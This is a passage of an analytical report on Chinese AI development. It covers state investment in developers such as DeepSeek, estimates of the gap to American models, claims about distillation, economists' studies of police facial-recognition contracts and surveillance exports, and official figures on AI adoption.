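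Other sources support part of their account. Zhang and The Information both found state investors in DeepSeek, and several state-led funds bought into Zhipu in 2025. Heavy losses across the industry are also plausible, because China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. The description of heavy losses fits DeepSeek less well, because Liang told investors that the company was not far from making a net profit, though he was trying to raise money at the time.

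The size of the subsidy is much harder to establish, because the ownership records do not show what each developer pays for state-supported computing or the terms on which each fund invested. A fund that buys shares at the same price as Tencent is making an investment that private investors also wanted to make. If it pays more than private investors would, or accepts worse terms, the difference is a subsidy.

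### What the developers want

DeepSeek gives the best view of a developer's own aims. In Momentum Works' translation of the leaked transcript, Liang says DeepSeek's models are meant first to be useful to the company itself, so that each one speeds up work on the next. He calls this the fastest route to AGI. Other products can wait, and the company once considered closing its consumer services, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) had reported the same priority two months before the leak.

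DeepSeek also departs from official priorities. The manufacturing plan favours world models, and the city of Beijing promotes embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines). Liang considers world models irrelevant to reaching higher intelligence and would leave embodied AI until AGI research has advanced further. He told a group of investors this, and a state fund still joined them soon afterwards. This suggests that a leading company can choose its own research programme, though DeepSeek was not defying an order, because the manufacturing plan gave it none.

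A shortage of compute has not made DeepSeek abandon the frontier either, though it has limited what the company can try. Zhang reports Liang's estimate that the largest American models have about 800 billion active parameters (the ones a model uses at each step), compared with tens of billions in China's most advanced models. DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the American ones even if it spent all its new funding on compute. It is therefore constrained by a lack of capital as well as a lack of chips, and export controls account only for the lack of chips.

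Commercial motives explain much of the rest. Liang told investors that DeepSeek has to make money, unlike Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but switched to open weights after DeepSeek's success, because its managers saw that they could bring both fame and paying customers. Its product director, Li Zixuan, added that American users would not trust a Chinese company's paid service without open weights. ByteDance has kept its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has withheld the weights of Qwen 3 Max, although AI Plus promotes open-source technology. If the state were dictating release policy, these companies would probably behave more alike.

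### Kimi K3 and the distance to the frontier

Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026 and published the full weights 11 days later. Kimi K3 ranked first on a leaderboard for frontend (user interface) coding based on blind tests by developers, according to Cheung and Wang. Fortune (2026) reported that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to approach the best American ones for at least another six months.

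A model can rank first in one kind of coding and still trail the best models overall. TIME reported early in 2026 that Epoch AI's broader index has put Chinese language models an average of seven months behind American ones. The newest measurement covers only cyber capabilities. In October, three months after Kimi K3 came out, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* placed the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai (Zhipu), 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in that area.

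The House chairmen write that one can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They cite a Zhipu model that an American developer found comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released five months earlier. Epoch's result differs by only a month or two, so the chairmen and Epoch disagree less about the facts than the chairmen's language suggests.

Some other measures make the gap look very small. In March 2026 the leading American model scored 1,503 on Arena, where users choose between two anonymous answers, and ByteDance's best scored 1,464. If 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, as in chess ratings, users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The Next Web describes the lead as less than 3%, but a percentage is misleading on such a scale. Many everyday questions are also too easy to separate strong models.

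Chinese founders often judge the gap to be worse than these outside measurements indicate. Liang put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and aimed to narrow the gap to between three and six months. In January 2026 Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie warned that the gap "may actually be widening", as The Standard's *Dazzling Chinese AI debuts mask growing pains* reported. Founders who need money for chips have a reason to stress how far behind they are, but they also know what their unreleased models can do. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) writes that the lag could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

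### How much comes from distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. American officials accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale without permission. The House chairmen write that federal investigators found major developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models, and they conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on distillation. Proof that the companies used fraudulent accounts would show that they collected the outputs, but not how much their models improved as a result.

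Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and compute, told TIME that he would expect a bigger gap without distillation. That is probably right, but it doesn't quantify the effect. TIME also reported that DeepSeek's model sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of distillation, because a model could pick up that phrase from ChatGPT conversations posted online. With distillation, a developer still has to train a model large enough to learn from the outputs. Liang also told investors that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, which suggests that American models did not supply all the company needed.

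If distillation was driving Chinese progress, that progress should slow after the crackdown. But the United States tightened access to rented chips in the same autumn, so a wider gap in 2027 could come from either measure.

### Pressure that leaves no record

Financial and ownership records don't show informal state control, such as a phone call from an official or a founder's decision to drop a project because he expects one. Liang told investors that "the government won't give me a single cent". ChinaTalk takes the remark to be about what would happen if DeepSeek failed, and warns against reading it literally because the Party has the power to coerce a small lab.

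DeepSeek's chip purchases are hard to interpret for the same reason. Liang said that DeepSeek's main reason for spending on Huawei chips was to support a domestic hardware ecosystem, and that it needed them less than its rivals did because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He may believe in the cause, want a second supplier in case American controls tighten, or be responding to what officials expect of a company as prominent as his, and the payments to Huawei would be the same in each case.

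Some state pressure is known only from press reports, such as those that the commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their most advanced models. The state can also influence a company without owning part of it. The CAC has no shares in DeepSeek, but it can withhold the clearance the company needs to offer a model to the Chinese public, and Liang's control over the other shareholders does not protect him from that.

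## Studies of government contracts: surveillance and innovation

Unlike informal pressure, government purchases leave a record, and China's finance ministry keeps a database of public contracts. A group of economists used it to study what happened to facial-recognition companies after they began working for the police. This work and the group's later study of exports are the closest thing to causal evidence on whether the Chinese state's demand for applied AI displaces other innovation.

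A government contract can reduce or increase a company's commercial work. Engineers who build a police system have less time for commercial products, and economists call the resulting drop crowding out. But the contract may also bring data, money or experience that makes commercial products easier to develop. If those gains outweigh the lost time, commercial work increases, which is called crowding in.

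### How police data can improve commercial software

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, chose facial recognition because it needs enormous numbers of faces for training, ideally the same faces from several angles. Chinese police collect this kind of material with street cameras. The data could reach a commercial product in four steps:

1. A police department hires a company to match faces across its cameras.
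2. The company trains its algorithm on the police video, and possibly on photographs labelled with names.
3. The algorithm gets better at recognising faces in general.
4. The company puts the improved algorithm into a commercial product, such as software that tracks shoppers through a store.

Even if the company isn't allowed to take the video away, the mechanism still works if it can reuse the algorithm trained on it. The amounts of data are large. In August 2018 a municipal police department in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. "Government data are the biggest source of data for AI firms like us," the founder of a leading Chinese AI company said in 2019.

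Beraja and colleagues put the argument into a small model. In simplified notation, it is:

Q = F(G, P, S, N)

Q is the company's output of commercial software, G is government data and P is private data. S covers other inputs the company can use in several products at once, such as tools for managing large datasets. N covers inputs it cannot share between products, mainly engineers and equipment. The company's output of government software follows an equation of the same form, with the same G, P and S but its own N.

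More government data raises Q directly. It can also raise Q through S if the company learns to handle large datasets, or lower Q through N if police work takes engineers away. If government data only replaces private data the company already had, little changes.

A police contract could reduce or increase a company's commercial output, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a company has ten engineers on commercial products, each finishing 0.4 products a year, for a total of 4. The contract takes three of them. If it brings little data, the remaining seven might speed up to 0.5 products each and finish 3.5, which is crowding out. If it brings a lot of data, they might reach 0.7 each and finish 4.9, which is crowding in.

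The gap between the two contracts in this example is 1.4 products, although the better contract adds only 0.9 compared with having no contract. The gap could be positive even if both contracts reduced commercial output. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman set out to measure this gap, so interpreting their result also requires knowing how output changed after each kind of contract.

### Comparing police contractors with one another

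The researchers identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies and searched for them in nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They found 28,023 public-security contracts involving at least one of these companies. To measure output, they counted the new software releases and major upgrades that companies must register with the industry ministry. As a check, they looked up the 103 releases listed in the stock-market prospectus of Megvii, a large facial-recognition company, and found all of them in the registration records. A neural network trained on 13,000 hand-labelled products then sorted the software into government, commercial and general use.

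Beraja and colleagues compared police contractors with each other, because companies that work for the police differ from those that do not, which would make a comparison between those two groups misleading. They called a contract data-rich if the prefecture, an administrative area below the province, had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median when it awarded the contract, and data-scarce otherwise. The first police contract was data-rich for 387 companies and data-scarce for 532. They measured how each company's output changed after that contract and compared the changes between the two groups, controlling for lasting differences between companies and for changes that affected the whole industry at once.

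After three years, companies with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products than companies with data-scarce ones, equal to 20% of what they had produced before the contract. They had also released 2.9 more government products. The commercial gap was about 1.0 products after one year and fell to 0.5 after eighteen months, and most of the growth came in the third year.

In the main estimates, companies' commercial output rose by about 5.8 products over three years after a data-scarce contract and 7.7 after a data-rich one. The additional data therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the increase at companies with data-rich contracts. Money, reputation and growth that would have happened anyway could explain the rest.

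To some extent, better companies won the data-rich contracts. The winners were older, had more capital (an average of $35 million against $20 million) and had already released more software. But their output was not growing faster before the contract, and controlling for age, capital, funding rounds and earlier output barely changed the estimate.

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman also tested several other explanations:

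- **Money, markets and tasks:** they controlled for the value of the contract, the wealth of the prefecture and the work the contract required.
- **Political connections:** they left out contracts with Beijing and Shanghai, and separately left out contracts in a company's home province.
- **Reputation:** they looked at subsidiaries whose parent company already had a government contract, for which a new one should reveal less about quality.
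- **Trivial products:** they counted only major releases, and separately only software that works with video, which needs the most data.

The result held in all of these tests. Whether data sharing is the cause is harder to establish, because camera density is only a proxy for access to data. The contracts do not show which images each company received or whether it reused anything it had trained on them. Some indirect evidence supports data sharing as the cause. Companies with data-rich contracts went on to release more software for storing and moving data, as one would expect if they were handling larger datasets. Data-rich contracts also attracted more bidders and lower bids, which suggests that companies saw some extra value in the work.

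The split between commercial and government software is also less reliable than the total. In tests, the neural network correctly identified the intended customer in a median of 72% of cases. The result did not change under stricter thresholds for calling a product commercial, so misclassification probably did not create the effect, but it does make the estimate of 1.9 products less exact than it looks.

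### From unrest to new software

Before the study was published, Bombardini (2021), in *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*, said that it and a companion paper were the first to show that government purchases of AI software have important effects on commercial AI. Police buy facial recognition for many reasons, including to fight ordinary crime, but Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, looked specifically at purchases that followed political unrest. They asked both whether the technology worked and whether it helped the companies that sold it.

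They measured unrest with GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. It recorded 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020. Censorship could distort such data, but Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and counts from sources such as Radio Free Asia showed very similar levels.

When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols.

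It is difficult to tell whether the systems then reduced unrest, because police buy them where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could make the technology appear to cause protests. To get around this, Beraja and colleagues used thunder, rain and visibility, which the police do not control and which affect whether people gather, especially on days when there is unrest elsewhere in China. They then asked whether the same favourable weather led to less unrest in prefectures that had bought more facial recognition.

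An increase of one standard deviation in a prefecture's stock of police AI cut the effect of favourable weather on protests by about a quarter. Facial recognition bought by banks, schools and hospitals had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that police systems are merely a sign of a better-run or more modern prefecture. This evidence is still weaker than the evidence on purchases, because the main estimate is of borderline statistical significance and the stock of police AI, unlike the weather, was not random.

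*AI-tocracy* then follows the companies. It treats a police contract as politically motivated if the prefecture had above-median unrest in the previous quarter. The estimates below are for software released within two years of a company's first such contract.

| Comparison | Extra products, all kinds | Extra commercial products |
|---|---|---|
| Companies without a contract | 10.7 | 5.1 |
| Companies with non-police government contracts in places with similar unrest | 9.8 | 5.5 |
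| The same, adjusted for company size and contract value | 4.0 (not significant) | 2.0 (not significant) |
| The same adjustment, using unrest predicted from the weather | 4.1 | 1.6 |

All the estimates are positive, but adjusting for company size and contract value cuts the commercial effect by more than half. Beraja and colleagues argue that this adjustment goes too far, because a larger payment is one of the ways a contract can help a company innovate. Their argument is reasonable if the question is whether police contracts help companies, but it means that money, rather than police data, may explain much of the effect. A range of roughly 1.5 to 5.5 additional commercial products is a fairer summary than the headline figure of about five.

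Companies with politically motivated police contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies with non-police contracts from similar places. Very few of these companies exported, so the relative increase is large, but the estimate depends on a small number of exporters.

### Exports of surveillance AI

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) studied the whole export market. It is still a working paper, which Kao lists as invited for resubmission to the *American Economic Review*. The group started with a Carnegie Endowment report on the spread of AI surveillance, then searched company websites and news reports, including those of 2,878 surveillance companies in a financial database. They found 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries.

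China had 250 export deals for surveillance AI and the United States had 215. Among the world's 100 largest economies, China sold to 83 countries and the United States to 57. Because China might export more of everything, the researchers then compared trade in surveillance AI with trade in other advanced technologies. After this adjustment, China's advantage in surveillance AI, measured by the chance that it had any deal with a given country, was 47 percentage points, the largest of any exporter.

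The number of deals is easier to interpret than the 47 points. Customs data have no category for AI, so the surveillance deals come from press releases and news, while the comparison figures come from official trade statistics for broad categories that include steam turbines and radioactive materials. Those statistics would include small shipments that no company would announce. China clearly leads on both measures, but its lead in the number of deals is modest.

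China's mix of buyers is more distinctive. Relative to its other advanced exports, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. The United States showed no such pattern. The comparisons between China and other exporters changed little when the United States was left out, in case American companies had under-reported embarrassing sales. Company bans on such exports don't seem to explain China's pattern, because it was similar, though weaker, before Microsoft introduced the first ban in 2018.

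Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of greater unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest raised the chance of a deal by 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on the controls. The group found no similar rise in purchases from the United States, or in mature democracies' purchases from China. The quality of elections also declined in countries that bought during unrest, but Beraja and colleagues don't claim that the technology caused this. Governments that are becoming more repressive may both restrict elections and buy surveillance AI. The decline was also similar, though less certain, among countries that bought from the United States.

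The exports are evidence that police demand in China helped create products that foreign governments and companies would pay for. They are much weaker evidence about Chinese research, because a city may buy a camera system even if the science behind it isn't new.

### What the contracts crowded in

These studies support crowding in, but only within facial recognition. Police contractors released more commercial and government software, and contracts that followed unrest were no worse for commercial output than police contracts in quieter places. This is evidence against the simple version of the argument that work for the security services reduces what companies produce for other customers.

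Companies that won no contracts could still have lost staff or customers to those that did. Beraja and colleagues looked for such losses among companies in prefectures with unrest, companies near the winners, and companies with the same parent as a winner. They found no significant losses, and the effect on companies near the winners was close to zero.

One of the positive results is suspiciously large. Companies without contracts in prefectures with unrest released about 24 more products over two years, more than twice the increase among companies that won contracts. Knowledge spreading from the winners probably didn't help other companies more than the contracts helped the winners. Some other change in those prefectures is a more likely explanation, so this estimate is weak evidence of wider benefits.

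All of this concerns software products. *AI-tocracy* calls them "frontier innovation", using the term for new products in an advanced technology rather than for frontier research. According to a footnote, they are generally "micro-inventions", meaning small advances rather than fundamental ones. In the registration records, a new pedestrian-counting tool and a much better way of recognising faces would each count as one release.

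Quality did not obviously suffer. *AI-tocracy* cites a ranking of facial-recognition accuracy by the US government's standards institute in which Chinese companies held the top four places. But the ranking does not show how much of that accuracy came from police contracts, and a company can lead in facial recognition without advancing the theory of machine learning.

Government contracts could have crowded out basic theory without any of these results showing it. If police spending across China drew talented graduates into facial recognition and away from university research on language or learning theory, the data would show the companies in the sample releasing more software, but not the papers those graduates would otherwise have written. The comparison between data-rich and data-scarce contracts could not reveal the loss either, because the effect would cancel out if both groups of companies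 gained equally from the shift in talent. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe harm to other kinds of AI or to other fields.

In an earlier version of *Data-intensive innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) modeled how companies choose which technologies to develop. They concluded that a surveillance state's demand for AI may promote growth by accident while distorting innovation and crowding out resources. The later findings on commercial software are compatible with this conclusion because they came from company records rather than a model. The published study adds that giving data only to selected companies may also keep new competitors out.

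The contracts therefore do not establish whether the Chinese state's preference for applications has harmed frontier research. They do show that a purchase for a narrow political purpose can have wider commercial benefits. Those benefits need not have been planned, since the police were buying a way to control unrest. The number of surveillance contracts is thus a poor measure of how much other innovation China has given up.

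### Language models need different data

The contract data in the two Chinese studies end in 2019 and the export data in 2021, before ChatGPT turned Chinese developers towards language models. The mechanism may not carry over to these models, because a chatbot learns mainly from text and code, and street video would do little to improve one. DeepSeek has used core researchers to label data, which suggests that useful training material is still scarce, but police cameras do not supply the kind that chatbots need.

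The state holds large amounts of text. Courts have judgments and case files, hospitals have medical records, and city governments have complaints and correspondence. Beraja and colleagues expected their mechanism to apply wherever government data is dominant, such as in health and satellite data. A company that trained a model on hospital records could probably build a better commercial tool for diagnosis, much as a police contractor could build better software for shops using police data.

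Government contracts are less certain to improve a model's general ability. A censorship contract, for example, might give a developer millions of forbidden posts, already labelled. The developer could use them to help its chatbot pass the CAC's content tests and to build a filter to sell to other companies, but they would be unlikely to make the model better at mathematics or programming. Court files might mainly improve legal reasoning. Products built with either kind of data would appear in the registration records as new commercial software, just as the facial-recognition products did.

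Compute also makes crowding out more likely than it was in the facial-recognition period. In the model, a company can use the same data for both government and commercial work, but it has to divide its chips and engineers between them. A chip running a police or court system can't train a new model at the same time. Because chips are scarce in China, a developer could struggle to buy a replacement even if the contract pays well. A contract that includes access to a state-funded computing centre could have the opposite effect.

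A good test would compare language-model developers whose government contracts gave them large amounts of text with developers whose contracts gave them little. It would need to track the performance of each developer's models, the research it published, and the share of its chips and researchers assigned to the contract. Counting registered products would not be enough, because one general model can support hundreds of them.

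## Adoption figures from factories, logistics and public services

Contracts and software registrations record what companies sold, but not how widely Chinese factories, offices and households use AI. Most published figures on use come from the government or its research bodies. According to these figures, about a third of larger manufacturers and half the population were using some form of AI by mid-2026.

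### A third of manufacturers, or a tenth

In September 2026 a research centre under the industry ministry announced that AI adoption in the "key scenarios" of manufacturing had reached 34.2%, up 5.5 percentage points on the year before. In *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%*, a news report on the announcement, 马 and 汪 (2026) also write that only 10.6% of manufacturers above the official size threshold used large models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. That threshold is annual revenue of 20 million yuan ($2.85 million), according to Allwork.Space (2025), so the figure excludes small workshops.

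The ministry says more than 30% of manufacturers above the threshold have adopted at least one AI technology, according to Xinhua's *China deepens AI integration in manufacturing amid industry boom* (2026). The planning agency has cited a higher number from IDC, a market research company. China Innovation Watch (2026), a newsletter, reports that industrial use of AI in the IDC series rose from 9.6% to 47.5% in a single year.

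| Figure | Who counted | What counted as adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 47.5% | IDC, cited by the planning agency | "Industrial AI penetration" |
| 34.2% | Research centre under the industry ministry | AI in "key scenarios" |
| More than 30% | Industry ministry | Any AI technology, larger manufacturers only |
| 10.6% | Research centre under the industry ministry | Large models, larger manufacturers only |

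The research centre and the ministry announced their figures without a sample size or a definition of use. The 10.6% figure is the most informative because it at least refers to a specific type of AI. Older tools, such as cameras that check products for defects, could account for much of the gap between 10.6% and 34.2%.

The centre probably relies on companies' own reports. In March 2022, Jiangsu's industry department told its cities to have local officials recruit manufacturers for the centre's online assessment, aiming to cover nearly all of those above the threshold within three years. The department wanted to link the results to subsidies, the choice of model companies and annual performance reviews. None of the 13 indicators at that time concerned AI, and it is unclear from the 2026 announcement whether its figures came from the same system. The old definitions were lenient, with a company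 counted as using digital design tools if it had two-dimensional drafting software.

Official counts of "smart factories" have a similar weakness. By mid-2026 China had more than 56,000 at the basic level, over 9,000 at the advanced level, more than 500 at the "excellence" level and 15 at the top. There are about a hundred basic factories for each one in the top two levels, so the total consists mostly of modest upgrades. Under a 2026 guide from Jiangsu, companies can score themselves, with 60 points suggesting the basic level and 90 the top one, though the score is only a reference.

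### A metal-parts factory and a robot that empties bins

Ruilijie Metal in Qingdao makes parts such as washing machine front panels. Small deviations from a design were producing expensive scrap, so the factory brought in an AI programming system. A team of 80 first spent a year collecting, cleaning and standardising technical drawings for the system to learn from. Xinhua's Korean-language feature *대기업 3분의 1 이상 도입...中 제조업에 부는 AI 바람* (2026) quotes the manager, Guo Weiwei, as saying that the system cut about a week from the development of each new order and that fewer defects saved the factory more than 3 million yuan a year.

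The feature doesn't describe how staff did this work before, though they presumably programmed more of it by hand. Nobody outside the factory appears to have checked the savings. If the 80 people worked full time, at an assumed 100,000 yuan each, preparing the data cost 8 million yuan. The savings would take more than two and a half years to cover that, not counting the cost of the software. That could still be a good investment, but few small manufacturers could spare 80 people for a year.

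None of the adoption rates in the table covers logistics. Xinhua's feature has a photograph of driverless vehicles moving containers at Qingdao's port but gives no measured gain. Xinhua does report figures for a smaller job, moving parts inside a headlight factory. JAKA Robotics makes a wheeled humanoid robot that finds items in tightly packed bins, chooses where to grip them and puts them in place. Its head of solutions, Li Zhipeng, told Xinhua that the time per bin at the factory had fallen from 105 seconds to 28, and the time to set the system up for new tasks from 12 months to 57 days.

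The robot became almost four times as fast "after on-site iteration", so the 105 seconds was probably its own early time, not a worker's. A worker who could handle a bin in 20 seconds would still be faster. The developer, which was exhibiting the robot at a trade fair, supplied all the numbers.

Claims about whole factories are even harder to interpret. CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, reports that one car plant raised production efficiency by 50% and cut manufacturing costs by 58%. The plant combined AI with robots, process engineering, quality management and new logistics systems, so AI may explain only part of the gain. Xinhua reports that the International Labour Organization (ILO) found efficiency gains of 20 to 30% at some Chinese manufacturers. *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026), an earlier ILO review covering seven other countries, called productivity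 gains "real albeit often unverified and uneven", a description that also fits the Chinese cases.

### Hotlines, courts and power lines

Local governments began using DeepSeek's models within weeks of their success in early 2025. By that March, at least 72 of China's thousands of local governments were using them, according to a Chinese think tank's count cited in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025). These early users mostly limited the models to customer and business services, and many places lacked the compute to do more. The Economist's *Six months after DeepSeek’s breakthrough, China speeds on with AI* describes similar uses, such as improving hotlines and interpreting policies.

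State bodies usually bought DeepSeek as an "all-in-one machine", a server with the model already installed. According to ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, which translates a Chinese trade report, the market for these machines soon cooled, and the version with the full-size model was selling poorly. A government that bought a machine but rarely used it would still count as an adopter.

Evidence from particular services is patchy. Manila Bulletin's *The rapid embrace of AI in China* (2026) reports that a Shenzhen court said its judges handled 50% more cases in a year, partly because of an AI tool. How much the tool contributed is unclear, and the number of cases doesn't measure the quality of the judgments. At Mount Tai, the state power company uses AI to spot 12 kinds of fault in drone photographs of power lines that inspectors found difficult and dangerous to reach. An employee told Xinhua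 that the system had found 31 hazards in 2026 and made patrols seven times as efficient.

Job advertisements are a useful check on adoption figures because hiring costs money. In PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), AI jobs made up 6.4% of Chinese postings in 2025, and the government and public sector overtook technology, media and telecoms in AI hiring intensity. An agency can advertise a post without filling it, but job advertisements are better evidence of serious intent than a list of governments that have installed DeepSeek.

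### General users, and the American comparison

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body that surveys internet use, counted 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025. That was 42.8% of the population and 141.7% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (王, 2026) reports an estimate that the total had passed 700 million, more than half the population, by mid-2026.

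Most users of generative AI in China use it for simple tasks. 央视新闻's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (2026), a state television report on the CNNIC findings, reports that 76% of users said they asked AI questions, while 32.5% used it for work summaries, meeting notes or slides. The report doesn't specify the sample size or how often someone must use AI to count as a user.

China Innovation Watch compares China's December figure of 42.8% with 54.6% in the United States. CNNIC's figure is a share of the whole population, including small children. If the American figure covers only adults, as is often the case in such surveys, that difference could explain much of the gap. Dividing the same 602 million users by China's roughly 1.1 billion adults would give about 55%, although some of those users are children.

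Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. The Wire China (2026) reported in February that Chinese adoption remained significantly below that of the United States and other major markets. Yet *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) cites earlier figures showing that 83% of organisations in China used generative AI, compared with about 65% in the United States.

China's 10.6% for large models is hard to compare with similar figures for the S&P 500, an index of about 500 of the largest American companies, because the Chinese figure includes companies with only $3 million in revenue and may count shallow use. Hunt and colleagues' *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that 11% of the American companies had AI deeply integrated into their business processes and 10% used it in production or service delivery, according to *From the firm- to the application-level*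 (2026), a review of research on AI adoption. The American study also found that deeper adopters did not consistently earn more revenue per employee. Neither country has yet shown that high adoption brings large gains across the economy.

### Is China worse at diffusion than at invention?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks China's ability to spread new technology lags behind its ability to invent it. He argues that spreading a general-purpose technology, one that can change many industries as electricity did, matters more than inventing it. In his account, the United States rose between 1870 and 1914 by spreading machine tools through almost every branch of manufacturing, though it did not dominate the most important inventions in electricity or chemicals.

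Ding, in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, offers several kinds of evidence that China could fail at this with AI:

- **Digital infrastructure:** China ranked 83rd in an international index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States.
- **Cloud computing:** over 85% of American companies used it in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate.
- **Small companies:** fewer than a tenth of small and medium-sized businesses had begun using data-based predictions by 2020.
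- **Skills:** China had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and far fewer papers written jointly by companies and universities.

Most of these measures predate 2024, and none is a direct count of AI use. They are reasons to expect slow diffusion, and the newer adoption figures are a partial test of that expectation. The growth to 700 million users may not be the strong counterexample it appears to be, because Ding had already made an exception for consumer services such as mobile payments, which spread very quickly in China, and chatbots may be another such service.

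Business use is the better test, and the results are mixed. A rise of 5.5 points in a year is real progress if the centre measured it consistently, but nine in ten larger manufacturers still don't use large models. The year of data work in Qingdao is an example of the kind of obstacle Ding means. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) finds, in a panel of listed Chinese companies, that the returns to AI depend heavily on how well the technology fits a company's industry.

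Cheap open-weight models should help adoption. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) argues that low prices and open models create a loop in which wide use improves the models and attracts more users. Luong counts over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, but developers anywhere can make them, so the number is weak evidence of adoption in Chinese factories. Open models can also suit companies that don't trust outsiders with their data, because these companies can run the models privately. The companies then have to connect their own scattered data to the model, a problem that sinocities also describes in *The "Low trust-Open Source" Paradox of AI Adoption in China*.

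In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* (September 2025), Matt Sheehan disagrees with Ding about the past, crediting China with about 20 years of using diffusion to move into more valuable industries. But he doubted that AI Plus would speed up diffusion, because local governments were short of cash, private investors had lost trust in the state, and AI is much harder to build into a business than a payment app.

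The second of those obstacles has since eased. Investment in Chinese AI reached about 250 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to CNNIC's report, or 182% of the total for all of 2025. If the 2026 figure includes DeepSeek's May funding round, that round makes up about a fifth of it, so the recovery may be concentrated in a few famous companies rather than the specialised start-ups that Sheehan thought factories would need.

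### Superficial projects and empty treasuries

Jamestown Foundation's *‘AI +’ Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* cites a single Zhejiang University professor for the complaint that Chinese AI projects are shallow. The professor wrote in February 2025, six months before AI Plus, that efforts to combine AI with other fields "remain superficial". This was an expert's impression rather than a count of projects. The slow sales of DeepSeek machines and the 10.6% figure are better evidence for the same conclusion.

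The shortage of money is better documented. Sheehan cites a Rhodium Group chart showing government revenue falling from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025, largely because local governments earn less from selling land. Some local governments have stopped paying employees or invented fines to raise cash. Richer places can still spend. The Economist reports that a Hangzhou district paid a maker of AI glasses 3 million yuan within eight minutes of its application. The city of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan in UBTECH to bring the company's robots into local car supply chains, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard.

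The ministries' plan for AI in manufacturing, translated by CSET, comes closest to an official reply. To counter shallow use, it proposes assessing how mature each company's use of AI is and sending teams of experts to work with industries and local governments. It also encourages "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers" for small companies that can't afford AI. But the vouchers would come from local governments, which does little for places that have already run out of money.

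### Why officials prefer high numbers

Sheehan explains that officials treat a plan like AI Plus as a signal and expect better appraisals and faster promotion for doing "something, anything" in response. He asked several people whether its 70% and 90% targets applied to six priority sectors or the whole economy and got different answers. Without an agreed measure, a local official can raise the adoption rate most easily by persuading more companies to report some use of AI. Officials also face pressure from rankings such as those in the September manufacturing report, which placed Anhui fifth in the country for AI in key scenarios and seventh for large models.

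The manufacturing plan's targets also reward quantity. Besides 1,000 industrial agents, the plan sets a target of 1,000 "benchmark" companies, which officials can select from the best factories without changing the rest. The reported growth may be real, but a jump in reported adoption after a target appears could come from more use, more reporting or a looser definition.

High adoption is also weak evidence of state priorities because people ask chatbots questions without any official telling them to. A sentence in the CNNIC report is more direct evidence: it says the focus of generative AI policy has moved from solving technical problems to an equal emphasis on applications and regulation. Because CNNIC is a state body, this supports the view that policy has tilted towards use, though the sentence describes policy documents, not budgets.

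Whether all this use has displaced any frontier research in China depends mainly on chips. *我国生成式人工智能用户规模超6亿人 日均词元调用量达140万亿* (欧阳, 2026) reports that an official yearbook released in November puts daily use at 140 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. That would be 200,000 tokens a day for each of 700 million people, about the length of a long novel, so automated software must account for much of it. This use competes with training for scarce chips. But small models need far less computing per token than large ones, and paying customers help fund research, so the token total does not show how many experiments, if any, Chinese labs had to give up.

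## Counts of research papers: surveillance, theory and safety

Unlike figures on AI use, research papers show what scientists chose to work on, so they are a better test of whether Chinese research leans towards surveillance and whether Chinese safety research stays hidden. But the totals depend on which papers a study covers, which topics it counts, and which country it credits when a paper has authors in several.

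### Half of Chinese papers, or about 2%

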